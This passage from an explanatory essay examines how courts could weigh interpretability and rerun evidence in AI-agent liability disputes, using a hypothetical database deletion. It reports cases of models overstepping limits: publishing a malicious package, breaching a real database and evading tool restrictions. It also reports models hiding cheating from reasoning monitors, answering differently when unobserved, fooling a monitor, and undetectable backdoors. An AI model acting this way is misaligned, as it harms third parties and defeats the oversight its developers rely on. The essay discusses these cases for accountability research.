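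Agreeing on one setting in advance didn't solve the problem. The scoring metric mattered most, but 59.4% of pairs still differed when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same metric. Another version of the statement, meant for a person affected by a decision, began by naming the part of the input that had mattered, which is closer to what a user and a developer would argue about. Even in its simplest form, with only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs differed.

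Mahale tested whether the circuits might be different descriptions of a single mechanism by comparing which test sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, but the kappa was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The median pair of circuits also shared just 4% of the connections that either contained.

Mahale proposes a filing criterion based on these measurements. The company declares every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs all of them, and finds the share π\* that lead to the commonest statement. It may file that statement only if

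π\* ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement that the regulator tolerates. At the loosest tolerance in the study, 20%, the commonest statement would have needed 80% of the total, and it had 41.1%. An advantage of this criterion is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct.

Circuits may still have some value as evidence. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27.5% of the pairs of real circuits led to different statements, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections, so the tool was finding something other than noise. The random sets were more stable for circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, but this was an effect of their size. A random set of 1,000 connections touches every component of the model, so it always leads to the same statement.

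A weakness of the filing criterion is that random sets of 1,000 connections would pass it perfectly. They all lead to the same statement, but that statement contains no information about how the model works. PCAST required accuracy as well as reproducibility, and a court should too.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second small model but hasn't run it, and says that nobody knows whether the flip rate would rise or fall in larger models. The 73.2% figure gives equal weight to every surviving combination of settings, and just over half of these used the same scoring metric because the cut-off eliminated most of the others, so it isn't the chance that two real experts would disagree. Real experts might have similar training and use the same default settings, so they could agree more often without being any more accurate. Still, if analyses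 of such a simple and well-studied behaviour produce contradictory statements, an expert who presents a circuit for a deletion by Opus 4.6 should have to show what results other reasonable settings would have given.

### Making interpretability auditable

Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to develop shared guidelines that an outside auditor could use. They start from mistakes that researchers already know about:

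| Method | Common mistake | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Treating a correlation as a cause | Follow up with an intervention |
| Activation patching | Relying on one altered prompt | Repeat with several kinds of prompt |
| Sparse features | Assuming a feature responds to every instance of its concept | Count the instances it misses |
| Steering | Assuming the effect carries over to new settings | Test it on varied tasks |

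They also recommend running any method on a scrambled or random model. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation there, its explanation of the real model deserves little weight.

The guidelines would come from a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into a paper, and revise them at any time. An auditing system would also record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each conclusion depends on. A lawyer preparing to cross-examine an expert could then quickly find out whether the expert's conclusion about the PocketOS deletion depended on a feature label that someone had since shown to be wrong. Because the guidelines would keep changing, each version would need a date so that a court could tell what counted as good practice when the expert did the work. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust such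 a system until people have tested and refined it, and that passing a checklist doesn't make a study correct.

Lee and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims by whether they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it identifies the same mechanism across repeated analyses and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if it correctly anticipates behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Probing does best on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Attention maps, which show what earlier text a model drew on, fail all three. Concept bottleneck models are clearly falsifiable, but they must be built to use human-defined concepts from the start, which rules them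 out for a disputed run of Opus 4.6.

The first two standards overlap with the *Daubert* factors and with PCAST's requirements. Prediction adds a test that a court could use quite easily. Before anyone reran the PocketOS agent, each expert could write down how often it would delete the volume under a set of edited instructions, and the judge could compare the predictions with the results. An expert who had explained the model correctly should predict its behavior better than someone who had read only the log. However, when Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar test on chatbots, the tools for reading activations gave no such advantage.

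### From an error rate to a probability

Suppose researchers had validated a test for introduced choices. It reports "introduced" in 80% of the cases known to be introduced, and in 10% of the cases known to be entailed. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a report supports one hypothesis over the other:

likelihood ratio = P(report | introduced) / P(report | entailed) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8

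Multiplying the odds from the other evidence by this ratio gives the updated odds that the action was introduced. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), a report of "introduced" raises them to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. In 100 such cases, the test correctly reports 16 of the 20 introduced choices and wrongly reports 8 of the 80 entailed actions as introduced, so 16 of its 24 reports of "introduced" are right.

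A juror who hears that the test gives a false report in only 10% of entailed cases might assume that the report is 90% likely to be right. The juror would be confusing the chance of the report given an entailed action with the chance of an entailed action given the report. The probability that the report is right also depends on the starting odds, and with even odds it would be 89%. Forensic statisticians therefore generally advise experts to present the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court.

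An "undetermined" verdict also has a likelihood ratio. If the test returned that verdict in 15% of introduced cases and 30% of entailed ones, the ratio would be 0.5, which is weak evidence that the action was entailed. A lawyer would then be wrong to tell the jury to ignore the verdict as a non-result.

Combining tests is riskier. Two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would have a combined ratio of 64, which would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 16 to 1. But if both tests tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds much less, and if it always repeats the first, it adds nothing. For example, an agent's stated reasoning and a ranking of the earlier text are both biased towards causes in the record, so an expert shouldn't multiply their ratios without measuring how often they are wrong together.

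The ratio is only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it. If the 10% came from 2 false reports in 20 entailed cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Even if the 80% were exact, the ratio could be as low as 2.5 or as high as 65. With 20 false reports in 200 cases, the ratio's range narrows to roughly 5 to 13. In *R v T* (2010), England's Court of Appeal criticised an expert for using likelihood ratios to evaluate a shoe print when the underlying statistics were too uncertain.

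### A study that could supply the rates

No such rates exist for real disputes about agents. Existing benchmarks measure whether a method finds a marked piece of text, a planted behaviour or a hint, which doesn't establish how often it can tell an introduced choice from an entailed action. There is also no public collection of disputes with agreed answers, and parties often keep the crucial records private, as with the instruction that PocketOS typed. Researchers could invent easy cases, but a test that correctly classifies "delete this volume" as a request for deletion might do much worse on the instructions that people dispute.

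A study like PCAST's would need to establish the right answers without using the method under test. The definition of entailment suggests how:

1. Collect runs from several models and products in which an agent deleted, bought or sent something, and include plenty of instructions that people could reasonably dispute.
2. Give each instruction, with its original files and rules, to several experienced practitioners, and have them do the task in a safe copy without knowing what the agent did.
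3. Have a panel with no stake in the result decide which of these attempts were competent. If any competent attempt left out the disputed action, the agent introduced it. If all of them included it and the panel can't find an acceptable alternative, count it as entailed. If the panel can't agree on what was competent, record the case as undetermined.
4. Give the original runs to analysts who don't know the panel's answers, with several analysts per case and all the settings fixed beforehand.
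5. Give the same runs to a comparison group who can read only the instruction and the log.
6. Publish how often each verdict occurred for each kind of case, and how often the analysts agreed.

The comparison group would show whether the technical methods add anything. If its members do as well as the analysts, a court wouldn't need technical evidence to decide whether the instruction entailed the action, though it might still want reruns to show whether a different instruction would have prevented the action. The published results must also include the undetermined cases, because leaving out the hardest cases would make any method look more accurate than it is.

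A validation study's design has to be right from the start, since statistics can't repair every flaw afterwards. The program of the *12th International Conference on Forensic Inference and Statistics* (ICFIS, 2026) includes a talk by Amanda Luby on which flaws in forensic validation studies researchers can fix, and another by Steven Lund on using validation data to interpret a particular case. Lund's topic would matter even after a successful study, because a test that works on average across many models could still fail on one of them. Before testifying about the PocketOS deletion, an expert should therefore run some of the cases with known answers on Opus 4.6 itself.

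## Manipulated explanations and control of the evidence

A test with a good record on known cases can still mislead a court if one side controls what goes into it. Premise 4 requires that no interested party shaped the result, and it could fail in four ways:

- Someone alters, withholds or fails to keep a record. This helps whoever the record would have hurt. A user might delete a careless instruction, and a developer might hold back its internal tests.
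- An expert runs many reasonable analyses and presents the one that suits the client. Both sides can do this, but the developer can try far more of them because it has the weights.
- A company builds or trains a system so that its explanations look good. Only developers and deployers are in a position to do this, so users usually lose by it.
- The model gives a misleading account of its own action. This helps the user if the model wrongly takes the blame, and the developer if the model wrongly cites the instruction or an innocent mistake.

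### Who holds the evidence

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a system for recording what groups of agents do. They start from the problem that the record of an incident is "produced by the suspects". In the PocketOS case, the evidence is probably spread out like this:

| Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| The typed instruction, project rules and files | PocketOS |
| The system prompt and the software that ran the loop | Anysphere |
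| The log of the deletion command | Railway |
| The model's full reasoning | Anthropic, perhaps Anysphere |
| Weights, checkpoints, training data and internal tests | Anthropic |

PocketOS could hide the sentence it typed, which might badly damage Anthropic's defence. But Anthropic has access to much more evidence. It can test earlier checkpoints and, as long as it keeps the weights, rerun Opus 4.6 and record the activations. PocketOS can only send prompts to whatever version is still on sale.

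A developer can also search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic did this in 2026, after its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises that were supposed to run without internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the fourth only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that almost no other developer could run such a search. A user certainly couldn't run one. The missed incident shows that a developer can honestly say it knows of no similar case when there is one in its own files.

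Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. That seems fair to the organisations, but PocketOS might want to cite the restricted-data case as evidence of a habit, and the missing details make it harder to show that the two situations were alike.

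An outside reviewer can see more evidence than the public, but the public then has to trust the reviewer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They had read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but readers still can't check whether the examples support METR's conclusion.

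METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a few weeks later, was missing more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second reader would be useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report put the speedup at less than a factor of two, while the private one gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. Both statements can be true, but the public one sounds much more certain. A developer's lawyer could do the same with a test report by quoting the average rate of a bad action and leaving out the range.

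Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgment. Forensic standards have the same problem, because researchers can't measure a method's error rate if the cases it was used on stay private.

### Choosing a flattering explanation

Researchers studied manipulated explanations well before coding agents became a concern. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for using a simple explanation to make an unfair model look fair. They showed that an explanation could closely match an unfair model's decisions and still appear much fairer than the model. A year later, Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, could produce harmless-looking explanations of a discriminatory model.

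*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that explanations computed after a decision can't serve the purpose of transparency laws when the interests of those giving and receiving them conflict. An engineer debugging a model wants to know what went wrong, but a bank explaining a refused loan wants an explanation that the customer can't challenge. There is no single correct explanation to compare the bank's with, because reasonable tools and settings give different ones. The bank can therefore pick a convenient explanation without designing its model to fool any particular tool.

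Later work partly supports this pessimism. Aïvodji and colleagues found in 2021 that a fairwashed explanation could also justify a model's decisions about people who weren't in the original data. But Shamsabadi and colleagues reported in 2022 that fairwashing can be detected, because the explanation tends to fit the model better for some groups than for others. For language models, Mahale's multiplicity study suggests that an expert would have many explanations to choose from even without cheating.

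Rerunning an agent is less exposed to this criticism, because the result is a count that the other side can check. The choice of edits still matters. Suppose an expert tries 20 edits that have no real effect, and tests each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to matter is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An expert who reports only that edit has told the truth about it and misled the court.

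### Systems that look better than they are

Training can make a model's explanations look better without improving its behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they trained a model hard to make its written reasoning look innocent, it kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it. Bailey and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a model's activations can also be made to look harmless to monitoring tools while the model still behaves badly. A developer could make written reasoning misleading by accident, for example by rewarding answers whose reasoning the graders liked. In a later dispute, the user would then read reasoning that omitted the worst of what the model did.

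A company could also arrange a group of agents so that no single agent seems to matter. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering". The but-for test misses such agents, as it misses any two causes that were each enough alone. Their proposed measure compares the effect of removing every agent with the effects of removing one at a time:

ρ = [v(all) − Σ v(each)] / v(all)

Here v is the drop in the chance of harm from removing agents. If each of two agents would have leaked a file on its own, removing either one has no effect and removing both prevents the leak, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the leak needed both agents, removing either would prevent it, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A court can infer from a value near 1 that the arrangement was responsible even though no individual agent was. It can't infer that anyone intended this, because engineers often add a spare agent for reliability.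 Sardianos and colleagues haven't calibrated the measure on real systems.

### When the model's own account misleads

An incident that Anthropic investigated shows how a model's account can mislead its developer. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials that one of these machines leaked to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

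In July 2026 Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In one of several experiments it had run by then, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately, and they classified 79% of the results as probably from real systems. The model's output during the run had clearly described only 1% that way.

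Anthropic also restarted the run just before the model committed to uploading the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of its behavior than it seems to, though the belief probably had some effect. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

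The original account was convenient for Anthropic because it made the harm look like the fault of whoever had set up the exercise. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, and Lindsey's experiment with inserted concepts shows that a model can report a planted intention as its own. But even if the error was innocent, it could have misled a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. An expert who uses an AI judge to classify an agent's actions could be misled in the same way.

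A model's answers also seem to depend on who it expects to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Neither party can therefore assume that the answer to its own question is neutral.

### Preserving the model and the record

A developer can make later changes to a model version detectable by publishing a hash of its weights, a short code that would differ if even one number were altered. An expert who later receives the weights can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. That would answer the objection that the expert tested a newer model, but it wouldn't prove that those weights produced the disputed command. To prove that, the server would also have to sign each response together with the hash of the model that wrote it. Storing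 the weights shouldn't be the obstacle, since Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

Logs can use the same idea. Each entry gets a code computed from its own text and the previous code:

h(i) = H( h(i − 1), entry i )

If someone edits entry 5, its code and every later code change, so they no longer match the codes the company has already published. Sardianos and colleagues point out that this protects the entries in the log but doesn't show that the log is complete. In their design, recorders outside the agents' control number every model call, tool call, message, memory change and delegated task, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. An action taken through an unmonitored route would still leave no gap.

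They also want the company to publish a signed statement, before the system starts work, of what it will record and for how long. A court could then tell whether the company had promised to keep a missing record. This would fill a gap in the US rules. A federal judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that destroyed them to keep the other side from using them. But that doesn't help much if the company never made the record, or deleted it on schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit.

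Under the *HANSARD* proposal, an expert could claim causation only with a sealed record and a counterfactual test, and could name a responsible party only if independent recorders at different organisations agreed. This standard is stricter than that of most courts, which routinely accept ordinary business records. It would probably rule out any finding about PocketOS. For closed models that change without notice, Sardianos and colleagues would rather make no causal claim than report a meaningless one. Their proposal is still a design, and they don't know whether it would be practical for a busy company to run.

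### Checking the experts

Fixing the analysis in advance prevents an expert from picking the best of 20 results, but only if the expert hasn't already seen them. A developer can test analyses privately and then file a plan it knows will succeed, which a user without the model's weights can't do. To counter this, the other side or the judge should choose some of the test prompts after both sides file their plans. Each expert should also run the other's plan, since a plan can be biased even if its author follows it exactly.

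Equal access would reduce the developer's advantage more directly. Courts can arrange this without making secrets public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed a defence expert to examine the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order. A similar order could let PocketOS's expert work on Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's offices. But the expert would have to learn unfamiliar tools from the opposing party's staff, and the work could cost more than the claim is worth.

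METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests what such access might look like. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, according to Akinai's Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), and has no veto over METR publishing its risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, as the November assessment showed, but METR can at least tell readers when redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, METR was able to say that the redactions mostly hadn't mattered.

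Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR itself disclosed the social ties. Anthropic's ability to withdraw authority is the most serious problem for litigation, because an expert who needs the developer's permission to continue has a reason not to upset it. A court-appointed expert would not have that problem.

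Access also has a technical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a behaviour in it that nobody can find by testing its outputs. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who can read the weights can't find it. There's no sign that any company has done this to a commercial agent, but the result means that an expert's failure to find a planted behaviour can't prove there isn't one.

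Replication is the easiest check when the necessary material is public. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute the company's reading of the model's reasoning. But repeating the restarts requires the model, and repeating the analysis of its activations requires the weights. It is better for an independent report to come out alongside the developer's, so that readers can compare two accounts of the same events. This happened with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), after Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

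The second team also needs its own methods. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the outputs in its September investigation, and it couldn't check all of their decisions by hand. Another team using the same graders might reproduce Anthropic's figures, including any mistakes the graders made.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, puts a company at a disadvantage if it holds evidence that is missing from a case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and products that reached the market before then remain under the 1985 rules. Because a directive works through national laws, a claimant also has to check whether their country has met the deadline.

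A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence consists of several billion model weights. The company can ask for disclosure too, so a user may have to hand over the original instruction.

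The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive tells courts to presume some of this:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company didn't disclose the evidence it was ordered to; or the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm; or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
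| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works. Weak interpretability methods therefore help the claimant and give developers a reason to fund better ones. But the claimant still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, which could come from rerunning the agent or comparing it with other models.

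ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. So the directive wouldn't cover Heyneman's Davos sponsorship or PocketOS's lost data.

The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission made in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have been more relevant to the PocketOS dispute. It covered fault-based claims and would in some cases have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and the AI system's output, a link that a claimant would otherwise need interpretability to prove. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules and the centre-right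 replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act imposes duties on companies but doesn't give victims a general right to damages.

### Moving the burden of proof

Shifting the burden of proof can't make an unclear case clearer. Suppose users bring 100 claims against developers, half of them valid. The evidence correctly settles 40 and leaves 60 undetermined, 30 valid and 30 invalid. If users bear the burden, the 30 valid claims fail, whereas if developers bear it, the 30 invalid claims succeed. Courts decide 30 claims wrongly either way, but the errors harm users in the first case and developers in the second.

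If developers start keeping better records because they now lose cases when they offer no evidence, and only 20 claims remain undetermined, the shift reduces the number of mistakes to about 10. It also reduces mistakes if most of the undetermined claims are valid, but nobody knows whether they are. This suggests making the presumption depend on disclosure, as the directive partly does. A developer that kept the logs and gave the other side's expert proper access would be in a better position than one that didn't, and a user who deleted the instruction would lose the presumption.

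Rebutting a presumption would still require better explanations. The developer will offer evidence from inside its own model, and Bordt and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to such evidence. If the court accepts it without testing it, shifting the burden of proof to the developer will make no practical difference. The developer should have to meet the same requirements as anyone else, including filing a plan in advance and giving an opposing expert access.

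Shifting the burden is probably the better remedy for now, because courts can use it before anyone has validated a method for tracing an agent's actions. It also relies less on interpretability. If Anthropic lost a case because it hadn't kept the records, the court would settle who had to pay for the deletion without deciding whether PocketOS's instruction had called for it.
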